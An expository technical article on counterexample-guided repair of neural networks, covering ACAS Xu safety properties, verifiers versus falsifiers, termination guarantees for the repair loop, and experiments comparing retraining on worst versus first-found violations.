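# Choosing and Weighting Counterexamples When Retraining Neural Networks

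## Retraining on counterexamples, and how a choice of counterexamples is judged

Counterexample-guided repair is a method for changing a trained neural network so that it obeys a formal requirement it currently breaks. A search tool looks for inputs on which the network breaks the requirement, engineers retrain the network on those inputs, and the tool then searches the retrained network. The process repeats until a search finds none. Researchers have applied it to aircraft controllers, image classifiers, database indexes, and networks whose only purpose is to prove that a physical system is stable.

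Ordinary training alone can't ensure that a network meets a safety requirement. Training adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it) to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on a finite set of examples. A low loss guarantees nothing about other inputs, and a safety requirement usually covers those too. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that a normal learning task tolerates some test errors while a formal requirement must hold over the entire domain, so randomly sampled training inputs are not enough.

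### The aircraft example

Most work on repair is tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first built it as a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised worries about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used.

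*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten requirements for these networks. Property 2 covers cases where an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Then "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score, which would make it the least advised action. This is a weak requirement, since the network may still advise a turn.

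Katz and colleagues tested 36 networks and found that 35 violated Property 2. They later judged this acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and in all 36 the previous advisory was a turn. The violation that repair researchers fix most often is therefore arguably not a defect. For Property 8, however, the tool confirmed a real discrepancy with the lookup table, which Katz and colleagues planned to remove by retraining. Property 2 is still a convenient benchmark, and ACAS Xu remains in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists 186 ACAS Xu tasks with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017 Katz and colleagues needed about 39 minutes per network, on average, to find the 35 violations. Searches probably take less time today than older repair papers report.

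A specification is a set of properties. Each property requires the network to map every input in a set $X$ into a set $Y$ of permitted outputs. A counterexample is an input in $X$ for which the current network's output is outside $Y$.

Retraining needs more than a yes or no, because a loss has to shrink gradually. The satisfaction function supplies the missing scale. It turns the network's output into one number that is negative exactly when the output breaks the property. For property 2, with $y_1$ as the score for "clear of conflict", Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, use

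$$f(y) = \max(y_2, y_3, y_4, y_5) - y_1.$$

Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 0.30 and the highest of the other four scores is 0.25. Then $f = -0.05$, the input is a counterexample, and its violation size is 0.05.

The size of a violation depends on the choice of satisfaction function, and any function with the right sign qualifies, including the one above multiplied by ten. Property 1, which covers the same inputs, requires $y_1$ to be at most 1500, and its satisfaction function is $1500 - y_1$. A violation of size 10 under property 1 is hardly comparable to one of size 10 under property 2. Ranking counterexamples by size across several properties therefore depends on how each property's function is scaled.

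### From infinitely many constraints to a short list

A satisfaction function $f$ turns the search for a counterexample into the problem of minimising $f$ over all inputs in $X$. If the minimum is below zero, the input that produces it is a counterexample. Otherwise, the network satisfies the property.

Tools that search for counterexamples differ in thoroughness. A falsifier runs a fast search, for instance by following the gradient downhill from several random starting points. Any violation it reports is real, but it may miss some. A verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, that proves there are none. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN, computes a guaranteed lower bound on a function over a whole box of inputs. If the bound is above zero, the box contains no violation. Otherwise the tool cuts the box into smaller ones, on which the bounds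 are tighter, and tries again. Early-exit verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, while optimal verifiers continue until they find the worst one.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, gave the whole task a precise form. Write $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $J(\theta)$ for a measure of how badly the network does its normal job, such as the original training loss or the distance from the original parameters. Repair then means solving

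$$\min_{\theta} J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } x \in X.$$

There are infinitely many inputs in $X$, hence infinitely many constraints, and no training procedure can go through them one by one. The loop replaces them with the counterexamples found so far, $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\min_{\theta} J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x_i)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, N.$$

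In each round, a search adds counterexamples to the list, and retraining then solves the problem for the longer list. The same procedure applies to a specification with several properties, with constraints for each property.

The finite problem is the full problem with most of its constraints deleted. If a network solves the finite problem and a verifier then finds no counterexamples, the network also meets the deleted constraints and so solves the full problem. Boetius and colleagues prove this whether "solve" means finding the best parameters overall or only the best in their neighbourhood.

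*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) warns of circular repair, in which a new fix undoes an earlier one. Keeping every old counterexample as a constraint prevents the simplest version of this, but retraining can still create violations at inputs nobody has checked, because changing shared parameters can alter the output anywhere. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues object mainly that retraining changes a controller globally and may introduce new failures. They add that methods that rely on fine-tuning give up any guarantee that the repair loop will end or even make progress. Their method avoids retraining and patches only the parts of the controller that need a different action.

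The retraining step is also less exact than the formula. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues approximate the constraints by adding a penalty to the loss for each counterexample that the network still gets wrong. Retraining this way sometimes fails to correct every counterexample. Boetius and colleagues saw repairs fail for this reason, and noticed that retraining the same network on a different set of counterexamples sometimes worked. The choice of counterexamples can therefore determine whether a repair succeeds, as well as how long it takes.

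### Learned proofs of stability

Much of the recent evidence comes from control engineering, where the network being trained is often a Lyapunov function. This function assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the resting point, is positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the system can follow. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares it to stored energy, because a system that keeps losing energy must settle where the energy is lowest.

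There is no general method for finding Lyapunov functions by hand, so researchers train neural networks to represent them. A network that meets the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states may still violate them between samples, so researchers again retrain on counterexamples. In this field, the loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A learner proposes a candidate, a verifier returns states where the candidate violates a condition, and the learner trains on those states.

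*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of one such round. The verifier divides the state space into regions where the candidate network is a linear function plus a constant, checks each region separately, and returns a counterexample for each one that fails. For a two-dimensional system and a network of eight neurons, ten of the sixteen regions failed.

Evidence from stability proofs applies only partly to repair. A network used only as a Lyapunov function has no other task, so retraining cannot damage existing abilities, though it can if engineers train the controller at the same time. An ACAS Xu network, by contrast, must keep giving sensible advice about near and fast intruders while engineers correct its advice about distant, slow ones.

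### Four choices and three yardsticks

Whoever runs the loop has to choose which counterexamples to retrain on, because a network that violates a property usually violates it on a whole region of inputs. They also have to choose how many to add per round, how different these should be from one another, and how heavily to weight each one in the loss.

If one tool returns ten counterexamples and another returns one, a difference in outcome could come from their number or their quality. Boetius and colleagues therefore set all their tools to return a single counterexample. When a falsifier produced several, they kept the one with the largest violation. Their experiments compare which counterexample to use but don't test how many to use.

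The most obvious measures are the number of rounds and the total time. A tool that searches longer for better counterexamples may need fewer rounds but more time overall. Search time also depends on the network that retraining produces. In an experiment with a simulated quadrotor, Li and colleagues found that a model trained directly on the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one from the CEGIS loop. A fair comparison of total time has to include the final proof and account for runs that never finish. Boetius and colleagues limited each ACAS Xu repair to three hours.

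The second way to judge a choice of counterexamples is by the side effects of the repair. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) measure the accuracy that a network loses on inputs outside the repair, which they call drawdown. The original training data for ACAS Xu are not public, so Boetius and colleagues instead compared each repaired network with its original on a grid of more than 24 million inputs, after removing the counterexamples. They recorded how often the two networks gave the same advice and how far apart their scores were on average.

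It is useful to measure both how far a repair moves a network's scores and how often it leaves the network's advice unchanged, because either measure alone can make a repair look harmless when it isn't. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues repaired one ACAS Xu network so that its scores moved by only 0.15 on average, but its advice matched the original on 14.5% of inputs. Presumably the original scores were often nearly tied, so a tiny shift changed which was lowest. A rival method, nRepair, kept 87.0% of the advice on the same network but moved the scores by more than 1,600.

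The third yardstick is whether the fix extends to violations not used in retraining. Before the repair, the experimenter collects counterexamples of the original network, sets some aside, and later counts how many of those the repaired network handles correctly. For instance, in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) repair classifiers from a small number of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool the network) and want the added robustness to extend to other inputs across the dataset. A perfect result on held-out violations is encouraging but limited, because they are violations of the original network and the repaired one may have new violations elsewhere.

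How much this last measure matters depends on the search tool. With a verifier, the loop cannot finish while the network still violates the specification anywhere. If a fix covers only the immediate surroundings of each counterexample, other violations will remain, the verifier will find one, and the loop will run another round. Poor generalization therefore adds rounds, but the finished network is guaranteed to pass every held-out test that the specification covers.

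With a falsifier alone, the loop stops when the falsifier finds no counterexamples, even though some may remain. Boetius and colleagues tried a gradient-based falsifier called BIM on the 34 ACAS Xu networks known to violate property 2, and it generally failed to find any counterexamples. A loop that relied on BIM alone would have stopped almost at once and returned defective networks as repaired. BIM worked well on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, so a falsifier that succeeds on one problem may fail on another. Testing the returned networks on held-out violations from another source would have exposed the mistake immediately.

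Many systems use a falsifier in the early rounds and switch to a verifier once the falsifier stops finding counterexamples. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that their verifier typically has to run only once. Boetius and colleagues often needed several more rounds after the switch, in which the verifier found violations that the falsifier had missed.

Held-out violations are still useful when a verifier is available, because the verifier may not finish and its proof covers only the inputs that the specification names. In the 2021 experiments of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, 28 of 36 ACAS Xu repairs succeeded, six hit the time limit, and in two the verifier stopped without an answer. When Boetius and colleagues repaired their digit-reading network, each specification required stable answers in a small neighbourhood around each of 25 particular images. They would have had to test separately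 whether the network also became more stable around other images.

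## What the worst violation guarantees that an arbitrary one does not

A repair loop that ends with a verifier's proof has solved the full problem, but whether it ends can depend on the choice of counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues study termination for optimal and early-exit verifiers. An early-exit verifier may return any violation, however small, so a proof that the loop terminates must hold even for the least helpful counterexamples.

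### A model with one parameter

Their example uses a model with a single parameter $\theta$, whose output for an input $x$ is $\theta - x$. The specification requires a non-negative output for every $x$ between 0 and 1, so the output itself can serve as the satisfaction function. Repair minimises $J(\theta) = |\theta|$ subject to this specification. Every $\theta$ of 1 or more satisfies it, and $\theta = 1$ gives the smallest $J$. Repair starts at $\theta = 0$, where every input above 0 is a counterexample.

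An optimal verifier returns $x = 1$, the worst violation. Retraining then finds the smallest $\theta$ with $\theta - 1 \ge 0$, which is $\theta = 1$. The next search finds no violation, so the loop ends.

An early-exit verifier may return $x = 1/6$ instead. Retraining raises $\theta$ only as far as this constraint demands, to 1/6. The verifier may then return 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, and in round $N$

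$$x^{(N)} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{N+2}.$$

Each of these inputs lies slightly above the current $\theta$, so each is a valid counterexample and raises $\theta$ to its own value. But $\theta$ never reaches 1/2. After a thousand rounds it is about 0.499, and the model still violates the specification on half of its inputs. More rounds won't help, because $\theta$ is converging to the wrong value.

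| Round | $\theta$ before | Counterexample | Its violation size | Worst violation size | Share of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 5/6 | 10% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 1/20 | 3/4 | 7% |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | 1/30 | 7/10 | 5% |

A verifier has to choose violations unusually badly to produce this sequence. If it picked at random among all the violating inputs, the distance from $\theta$ to 1 would halve in an average round. The example therefore shows only that early-exit verifiers carry no guarantee, not that they usually fail. But real search tools go through the input space in a systematic order rather than picking at random, and that order can repeatedly yield unhelpful counterexamples.

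### A guaranteed share of the worst violation

The last column of the table explains the failure: the counterexamples capture a smaller and smaller share of the worst violation. Suppose the verifier instead guarantees at least a share $a$ of it every time. The worst violation at any $\theta$ below 1 has size $1 - \theta$, so the returned input satisfies $x - \theta \ge a(1 - \theta)$. Retraining moves $\theta$ to $x$, and the remaining gap is

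$$1 - x = (1 - \theta) - (x - \theta) \le (1 - a)(1 - \theta).$$

Each round multiplies the gap by at most $1 - a$. With $a = 0.5$, the gap falls below 0.01 within seven rounds, since $0.5^7$ is about 0.008. With $a = 0.1$, reaching the same accuracy can take 44 rounds.

Something similar holds for a much larger class of problems. Solving a problem for the constraints collected so far, adding the most violated one and repeating is far older than neural network repair. Optimisation researchers call this the Blankenship–Falk algorithm, after a paper of 1976. It is closely related to the exchange methods, which may also drop old constraints as they add new ones. Oustry and Cerulli (2023), in *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles*, asked what happens when the search finds only a share $a$ of the worst violation. They proved that after $k$ rounds the cost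 differs from its optimal value by at most

$$\frac{C}{a^2\,(k+2)},$$

where $C$ depends on the problem. Settling for half of the worst violation can therefore quadruple the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy, and settling for a tenth can multiply it by a hundred. These are upper limits, so the real penalty may be much smaller. The proof also needs a strongly convex cost (one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and constraints that are linear in the parameters. A network with hidden layers doesn't meet the second condition.

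An early-exit verifier can guarantee a share of the worst violation if the user repeatedly asks for larger violations. After the verifier finds a violation of size $s$, the user asks for an input whose violation is larger than $2s$. If there is one, it replaces the first, and the user repeats the query with the new value of $s$. If there is none, the current counterexample has at least half the worst violation. In the example at $\theta = 0$, the verifier might return a violation of 1/6, then 0.4 when asked for more than 1/3, then 0.9 when asked for more than 0.8, and then nothing. The drawback is that the last query requires a proof that no such input exists, which is usually the slow part of verification.

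A guaranteed share of the worst violation brings $\theta$ arbitrarily close to 1, but the loop may never end. If the verifier always returns exactly half of the worst violation, $\theta$ passes through 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 but never reaches 1. *A Feasible Point Adaptation of the Blankenship and Falk Algorithm* (2011) says such methods generally fail to reach a point satisfying every constraint in a finite number of rounds. It proposes a modified algorithm that does, under mild assumptions.

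A simpler remedy is to train for slightly more than the specification requires. Suppose retraining must bring the output to at least 0.01 at every listed counterexample, while the verifier still searches for outputs below zero. If the verifier returns a counterexample with exactly half of the worst violation each time, the loop now ends after six retrainings. With the perverse verifier, it ends within 100 rounds, because each new counterexample lies above the current $\theta$ and retraining then places $\theta$ at least 0.01 above that counterexample. The drawback is that the final $\theta$ may be as high as 1.01.

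### Why corners make the loop end

Boetius and colleagues prove that, even without such a margin, the loop ends for two classes of model if the verifier returns the worst violation and retraining satisfies every constraint on the list.

One class consists of models whose satisfaction function is linear in the input, where the input set is a closed shape with flat sides. It includes linear regression, linear support vector machines, and networks with no nonlinear step between their layers. A linear function over such a shape always takes its lowest value at a corner, so a worst violation can always be found at one. Once a corner is on the list, retraining keeps the model correct there, so the verifier cannot return it again. Each round therefore adds a new corner, and because the shape has finitely many, retraining ends after a finite number of rounds.

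The other class covers single neurons, including linear classifiers, with a box as the input set. A neuron's output need not be linear, but it only rises or only falls as one input increases and the others stay fixed. From any worst violation, we can therefore move one input at a time to a side of the box without raising the satisfaction function. After we have moved every input, we are at a corner that is an equally bad violation. If the verifier reports that corner, the same counting argument applies.

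"Finitely many" can still be a lot. A box with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, has 32 corners. A box around a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has $2^{784}$, which is more than $10^{230}$. The theorem guarantees that the process ends, but not that it ends in a practical amount of time.

The proof also shows that the worst violation helps by limiting the verifier to a finite set of answers. The size of the violation does not matter. In the one-parameter example, a verifier that reported only corners would have to return $x = 1$, since the model already satisfies the specification at $x = 0$.

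### Listing the candidates in advance

If every worst violation is at a known corner, no search is needed. Boetius and colleagues used this to repair a learned database index, in which small models predict where a key sits in a sorted list. The models in the index's second stage are straight lines with one input, the key. Each property limits the error of the predicted position over an interval of keys. An interval has two ends, so two constraints replace the infinitely many in each property. The repair minimizes the mean squared error, a convex quadratic function, under these linear constraints. It is therefore a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that existing software solves exactly.

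They compared this with SpecRepair and Ouroboros, which both run the counterexample loop, at two error bounds. The success rates include models that needed no repair.

| Method | Error bound 100 | Error bound 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program | 72% | 97% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |

The quadratic program finds a repair whenever one exists, so presumably no straight line meets the specification for the remaining 28% and 3% of models. At the tighter bound, SpecRepair therefore failed on about a fifth of the repairable models, and Ouroboros failed on more than half.

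These models are linear, so the theorem guarantees that the loop ends if the verifier returns worst violations and retraining satisfies every listed constraint. SpecRepair's penalties do not ensure the second condition, so the retraining step is probably the problem, and better counterexamples would not have fixed it.

### Minimal counterexamples in program synthesis

Researchers who use the CEGIS loop to generate programs had already asked whether some counterexamples are better than others. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) compares a verifier that returns the smallest counterexample, under an ordering of the inputs fixed in advance, with one that returns any counterexample.

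In one of their examples, a program must recognise a rectangle on a grid of whole numbers, with opposite corners at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. If the verifier always returns the counterexample nearest the centre, the points $(0,2)$, $(0,-2)$, $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$ determine all four sides. An arbitrary counterexample might be a thousand steps away and give the learner very little information. It looks as though minimal counterexamples should make more programs learnable.

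Jha and Seshia prove that a learner can succeed with minimal counterexamples exactly when it can succeed with arbitrary ones. In their setting, inputs are natural numbers or can be numbered like them, so the learner can find the minimal counterexample itself by asking the verifier about input 0 alone, then 1, then 2, until one fails. This may take many extra questions, but the theorem concerns only whether the learner eventually settles on a correct program.

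The result is consistent with the one-parameter example because the settings differ. A learner cannot check the real numbers between 0 and 1 one at a time. The learner in the repair loop also makes no extra queries. It picks the parameters with the lowest objective value that fit the listed counterexamples, then receives the next counterexample. The doubling procedure described above is roughly the equivalent of such queries for continuous inputs, and it too recovers much of what the early-exit verifier lacks.

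Boetius and colleagues treat the worst violation as a special case of a minimal counterexample. The correspondence is slightly inexact because Jha and Seshia's ordering is fixed, whereas retraining a network can change which inputs violate the specification most.

### Whole networks

The corner argument does not hold for networks with hidden layers. The worst violation may lie anywhere inside the input set, and it can move whenever retraining changes the parameters.

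If the input set is unbounded, even an optimal verifier may keep the loop running forever. Boetius and colleagues show this with a small artificial network whose satisfaction function, in its simplest form, is

$$\max(0,\ \theta - x) + \max(0,\ -\theta) - 1,$$

with $x$ free to be any real number and with $\max(0, -\theta)$ as the cost. All non-negative values of $\theta$ cost nothing, so suppose training starts at $\theta = 1$. The worst violations are then all the inputs from 1 upwards, equally bad. Say the verifier returns $x = 1$. Retraining can fix this for free by raising $\theta$ to 2, whereupon $x = 2$ is a worst violation, and so on without end. The only solution that minimises the cost is $\theta = -1$, and the loop moves further from it in every round. If $x$ could not exceed 10, the chase would end once $\theta$ reached 11.

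Practical specifications nearly always have bounded input sets, and for these Boetius and colleagues leave open whether the repair loop always ends. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) still describes the loop as having no general guarantee that it ends. No later work seems to have settled their exact question, but an older argument settles a slightly weaker version.

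Mutapcic and Boyd (2008), in *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, let the loop stop once the worst violation is no larger than a small tolerance $t$. Suppose that in some round the parameters are $\theta_k$ and the verifier returns an input with a violation larger than $t$. All later parameters satisfy the constraint at that input. The satisfaction function there has therefore changed by more than $t$. If it can change by at most $G$ per unit of distance between parameters, then all later parameters lie more than $t/G$ away from $\theta_k$. This is true of every round, so no two rounds can have parameters closer together than $t/G$. Only so many points with that spacing fit into a ball of radius $R$, and with $n$ parameters the number of rounds is at most

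$$\left(\frac{RG}{t} + 1\right)^n.$$

Mutapcic and Boyd wrote about convex problems, but they point out that this proof doesn't need convexity. It therefore applies to ordinary networks on bounded input sets, as long as the parameters stay within a bounded region and every retraining satisfies the whole list.

The tolerance $t$ can also serve as a training margin. Suppose retraining must raise the satisfaction function to at least $t$ at every listed counterexample, and the verifier then returns any point where the function is below zero. The function again changes by more than $t$ between each listed counterexample and the new one, so the same bound follows and the loop ends with no violations left. With a margin, the verifier can therefore return any counterexample, not just the worst one.

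The bound is useless for predicting the number of rounds. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, so even if $RG/t$ were only 1, the bound would be $2^{13{,}305}$, which has about 4,000 digits. Mutapcic and Boyd typically needed about ten rounds on their own convex problems. In one of their tests, with 50 variables, searching exactly for the worst violation reduced violations in fewer rounds than searching with a relative accuracy of only 10%.

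The assumption that every retraining succeeds is harder to justify than the rest, because suitable parameters may not exist and it can be hard to find out whether they do. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies whether changing at most $k$ parameters can repair a network. When the new values come from a finite grid, the paper places this problem in a complexity class generally thought to be harder than NP, and conjectures that the problem is among the hardest in that class.

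Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, reaches a similar result for contraction metrics, functions which prove that neighbouring paths of a system draw together. The verifier checks a fixed grid of points and requires enough slack at each to cover the space between them. If the learner always achieves that slack at every listed point, any violation the verifier returns must be a new grid point, so the loop ends at the latest when the grid runs out. Again, the verifier need not return the worst point. Preciado warns that this bound on the number of rounds can be enormous, and that the learner he runs, which takes a fixed number of gradient steps, has no such guarantee.

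Preciado also identifies a way for the loop to stall that no choice of counterexample can fix. If the learner trains with a smaller margin than the verifier requires, a candidate can have zero training loss everywhere and still fail verification. Retraining on any counterexample, including the worst one, then changes nothing. Preciado therefore sets the training margin above the verifier's current requirement. This removes the stall for that candidate, but in his matched experiments with polynomial metrics it did not lead to more certified results.

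Other researchers obtain a guarantee by restricting which candidates the loop may propose. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) describes work that limits Lyapunov functions to simple families, such as weighted sums of fixed terms, so that the acceptable parameters form a convex set. The learner can then use a cutting-plane method. Many of these methods propose a point near the middle of the region not yet ruled out, so any counterexample removes a substantial part of it.

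The one-parameter example shows why this works. If $\theta$ is restricted to values between 0 and 1.5, the first proposal is the midpoint, 0.75. Any counterexample lies above 0.75, so the next midpoint lies above 1.125 and satisfies the specification. The perverse verifier could keep retraining from succeeding only because retraining always chose the optimal $\theta$, which was the smallest value the list of counterexamples allowed. The midpoint rule may not choose the optimal $\theta$. Kresse and colleagues patch a controller instead of retraining it. Their proof that the method terminates relies on the controller having finitely many regions, with finitely many actions available in each, and on checking finitely many time steps.

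None of these results fully explains why repair with early-exit verifiers usually terminates, as it did in most of the network experiments by Boetius and colleagues, who leave the question to future work. Part of the reason may be that gradient training moves in steps of finite size, so it tends to satisfy a constraint by slightly more than required. This would give the repair loop a small margin.

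## Worst and first-found violations compared in experiments

In theory, an early-exit verifier can keep a repair loop running forever. Boetius and colleagues tested in 2023 whether this matters for actual networks. Training on the worst violations usually took fewer rounds than training on the first ones found. On the two larger kinds of network, however, finding the worst violations took more time than the fewer rounds saved.

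### One verifier with two stopping rules

Boetius and colleagues ran a single verifier, ERAN, in two modes, because two different verifiers would differ in much more than the counterexamples they return. ERAN computes bounds on the network's outputs and, if these are inconclusive, passes an exact optimisation problem to a solver. In early-exit mode, the solver stops at the first input for which the satisfaction function is below a small negative threshold. In optimal mode, it continues until it has proved that no input gives a lower value than the one it has found. For ACAS Xu, ERAN also splits the input box into smaller ones and examines several at once. Early-exit mode stops when any box yields a counterexample, while optimal mode has to search them all.

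Both modes fed the same retraining procedure, the penalty method from SpecRepair. The experiments covered four kinds of network:

| Network | Hidden neurons | Repairs | What each repair must guarantee | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 34 | Property 2 | 3 hours |
| MNIST (recognises handwritten digits) | 880 | 50 | Correct answers close to 25 chosen images | 3 hours |
| CollisionDetection (predicts whether two particles collide) | 20 | 100 | Correct answers close to 10 chosen inputs | 1 hour |
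| Database index, first stage | 32 | 50 | A predicted block at most one away from the true one | 1 hour |

The 34 ACAS Xu repairs start from 34 different networks. All 50 MNIST repairs start from the same network and differ only in the images, so they provide less evidence about how other image classifiers would behave. Each MNIST specification has 25 properties, one per image, and the loop checks them separately, so a round can add as many as 25 counterexamples in either mode.

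### Fewer rounds, more time

In their conference talk, Boetius and colleagues gave the percentage of repairs in which each mode was faster. They counted two running times as equal if they differed by at most 30 seconds. Some rows add up to less than 100% because some repairs failed.

| Network | Fewer rounds: worst / first-found / equal | Less time: worst / first-found / equal |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 79% / 18% / 3% | 0% / 97% / 3% |
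| MNIST | 56% / 20% / 24% | 6% / 86% / 8% |
| CollisionDetection | 56% / 28% / 9% | 9% / 10% / 74% |
| Database index | 0% / 0% / 92% | 0% / 0% / 92% |

The ACAS Xu result for rounds probably favors worst violations more than the percentages suggest. The early-exit verifier won on 18% of the 34 networks, which is six, and the optimal verifier ran out of time on exactly six. These are presumably the same networks, counted as wins for the early-exit verifier because only it finished. If so, worst violations saved rounds on 27 of the 28 networks that both modes repaired and tied on the other.

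Retraining on the worst violations still took longer than retraining on the first ones found. An optimal verifier has to rule out every worse input before it can return anything, so each search takes roughly as long as a full proof. An early-exit verifier needs that long only once, at the end, when no counterexamples remain.

A simple model shows when the extra searching would pay off. Suppose a full search takes time $P$, finding a first violation takes $E$, and retraining takes $R$. Worst violations need $m$ retrainings and first-found violations need $n$. Both modes finish with a full proof, which cancels out, so worst violations save time only if

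$$\frac{n}{m} > \frac{P + R}{E + R}.$$

Suppose a full search takes 100 seconds and finding a first violation takes 10. If retraining also takes 10 seconds, the early-exit verifier would need more than 5.5 times as many rounds before it took longer overall. If retraining takes 1,000 seconds, 9% more rounds would be enough. The 2023 experiments were probably close to the first case. On MNIST, for example, each retraining run covered only a tenth of the training data. Worst violations could compare more favorably for a model that takes hours to retrain, provided a verifier can still find them in a model that large.

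Boetius and colleagues never saw the endless loop that theory allows. Neither mode took an unusually high number of rounds, and every failed repair either ran out of time or got stuck in retraining. It may have helped that retraining had to bring the satisfaction function to at least 0.0001 at each counterexample, rather than just to zero. A small training margin of this kind can guarantee that the loop ends.

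### Success rates and accuracy

Repair with the early-exit verifier succeeded for all 34 ACAS Xu networks and all 50 MNIST cases. With the optimal verifier, it succeeded for 28 (82%) of the ACAS Xu networks and 48 (96%) of the MNIST cases, and the difference was due to timeouts. On the small networks, both verifiers had the same success rates, 90% for CollisionDetection and 92% for the database index.

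On CollisionDetection, the two modes succeeded equally often but not always on the same cases. Each mode succeeded in 90 of the 100 cases, and at least one succeeded in 93, so at least three cases were repairable only with worst violations and at least three only with first-found ones. Timeouts are unlikely to explain this, because the network has only 20 neurons. Boetius and colleagues attribute the differences between search tools on these small networks to failed retraining.

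Accuracy after repair was almost the same with worst violations as with first-found ones. For ACAS Xu, where accuracy means agreement with the original network's advice, the median was 99.6% in both modes. On MNIST it was 97.4% with worst violations and 97.5% with first-found ones, on CollisionDetection 89.8% and 90.2%, and on the database index 90.9% in both modes. These medians include only the cases that every search tool in the study managed to repair, so they leave out some of the hardest ones.

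Among the 28 ACAS Xu networks that both modes repaired, using worst violations gave higher accuracy on 14, lower accuracy on one, and the same accuracy on 13. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it might come from the smaller number of retraining rounds, since each round can disturb the network a little. But the gap never exceeded 0.3 percentage points. Worst violations had no similar advantage in how far the scores moved, with smaller changes on 11 networks and larger ones on 15. To improve accuracy, Boetius and colleagues recommend adjusting the initial penalty weight to the size of the violations instead of changing the search tool.

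### A fast falsifier as a third option

A falsifier can search for large violations without proving that it has found the largest one. The gradient-based falsifier BIM keeps descending the satisfaction function after its value crosses zero, so it can end up well inside the violating region.

Boetius and colleagues used BIM on MNIST until it found no more violations, then switched to the early-exit verifier. BIM was about ten times faster than the verifier and could still find larger violations. The table gives the share of the 50 MNIST cases in which each method was the fastest.

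| Method | Fastest in |
|---|---|
| BIM, then early-exit verifier | 70% |
| Early-exit verifier alone | 26% |
| SpecAttack, then early-exit verifier | 2% |
| Optimal verifier alone | 0% |
| Two best methods within 30 seconds | 2% |

In about a quarter of the cases, a search tool that was ten times faster still made the whole repair slower. One likely reason is that the verifier often had to run extra rounds after BIM had finished, and those rounds are the slow ones.

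Boetius and colleagues don't explain why BIM failed on ACAS Xu. Perhaps the violating regions are small and most downhill paths end somewhere harmless.

SpecAttack, the search method from SpecRepair, did find counterexamples there, about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier. Total repair time improved by a smaller factor. SpecAttack reduced the number of rounds in many cases but increased it in others, and it sometimes made the verifier's final searches slower. The counterexamples used in training can therefore change how hard the repaired network is to verify, an effect that counting rounds alone would miss.

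The ranking of the two falsifiers reversed on MNIST. SpecAttack's running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and MNIST has 784 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu. On MNIST it was not noticeably faster than the early-exit verifier, and its violations tended to be smaller. Running a falsifier and then the optimal verifier was also no better than using the early-exit verifier.

### The earlier remark in SpecRepair

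The paper that introduced SpecRepair shares two authors with the 2023 study and seems to contradict it. SpecRepair's search tool minimises the satisfaction function and could stop as soon as the value becomes negative, but Bauer-Marquart and colleagues write that continuing to the minimum "ultimately results in more successful repairs". They give no table or numbers for this, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or on which networks it appeared.

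They did act on it when choosing an optimisation method. In a preliminary test on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, they compared three methods and chose the one that reached the lowest values of the satisfaction function, although another was faster. But the test measured only the searches, so it is not evidence that lower values lead to better repairs.

The most likely reason the two papers' results differ is the time needed to find a large violation. SpecRepair looks for counterexamples with a falsifier, whose searches took a median of 6.5 seconds per ACAS Xu repair, against 264.7 seconds for verification. Continuing the search to the minimum therefore adds at most a few seconds, and saves many times that if it avoids a single call to the verifier. In the 2023 comparison, the optimal verifier had to prove that its counterexample was the worst, and this proof was the slow part.

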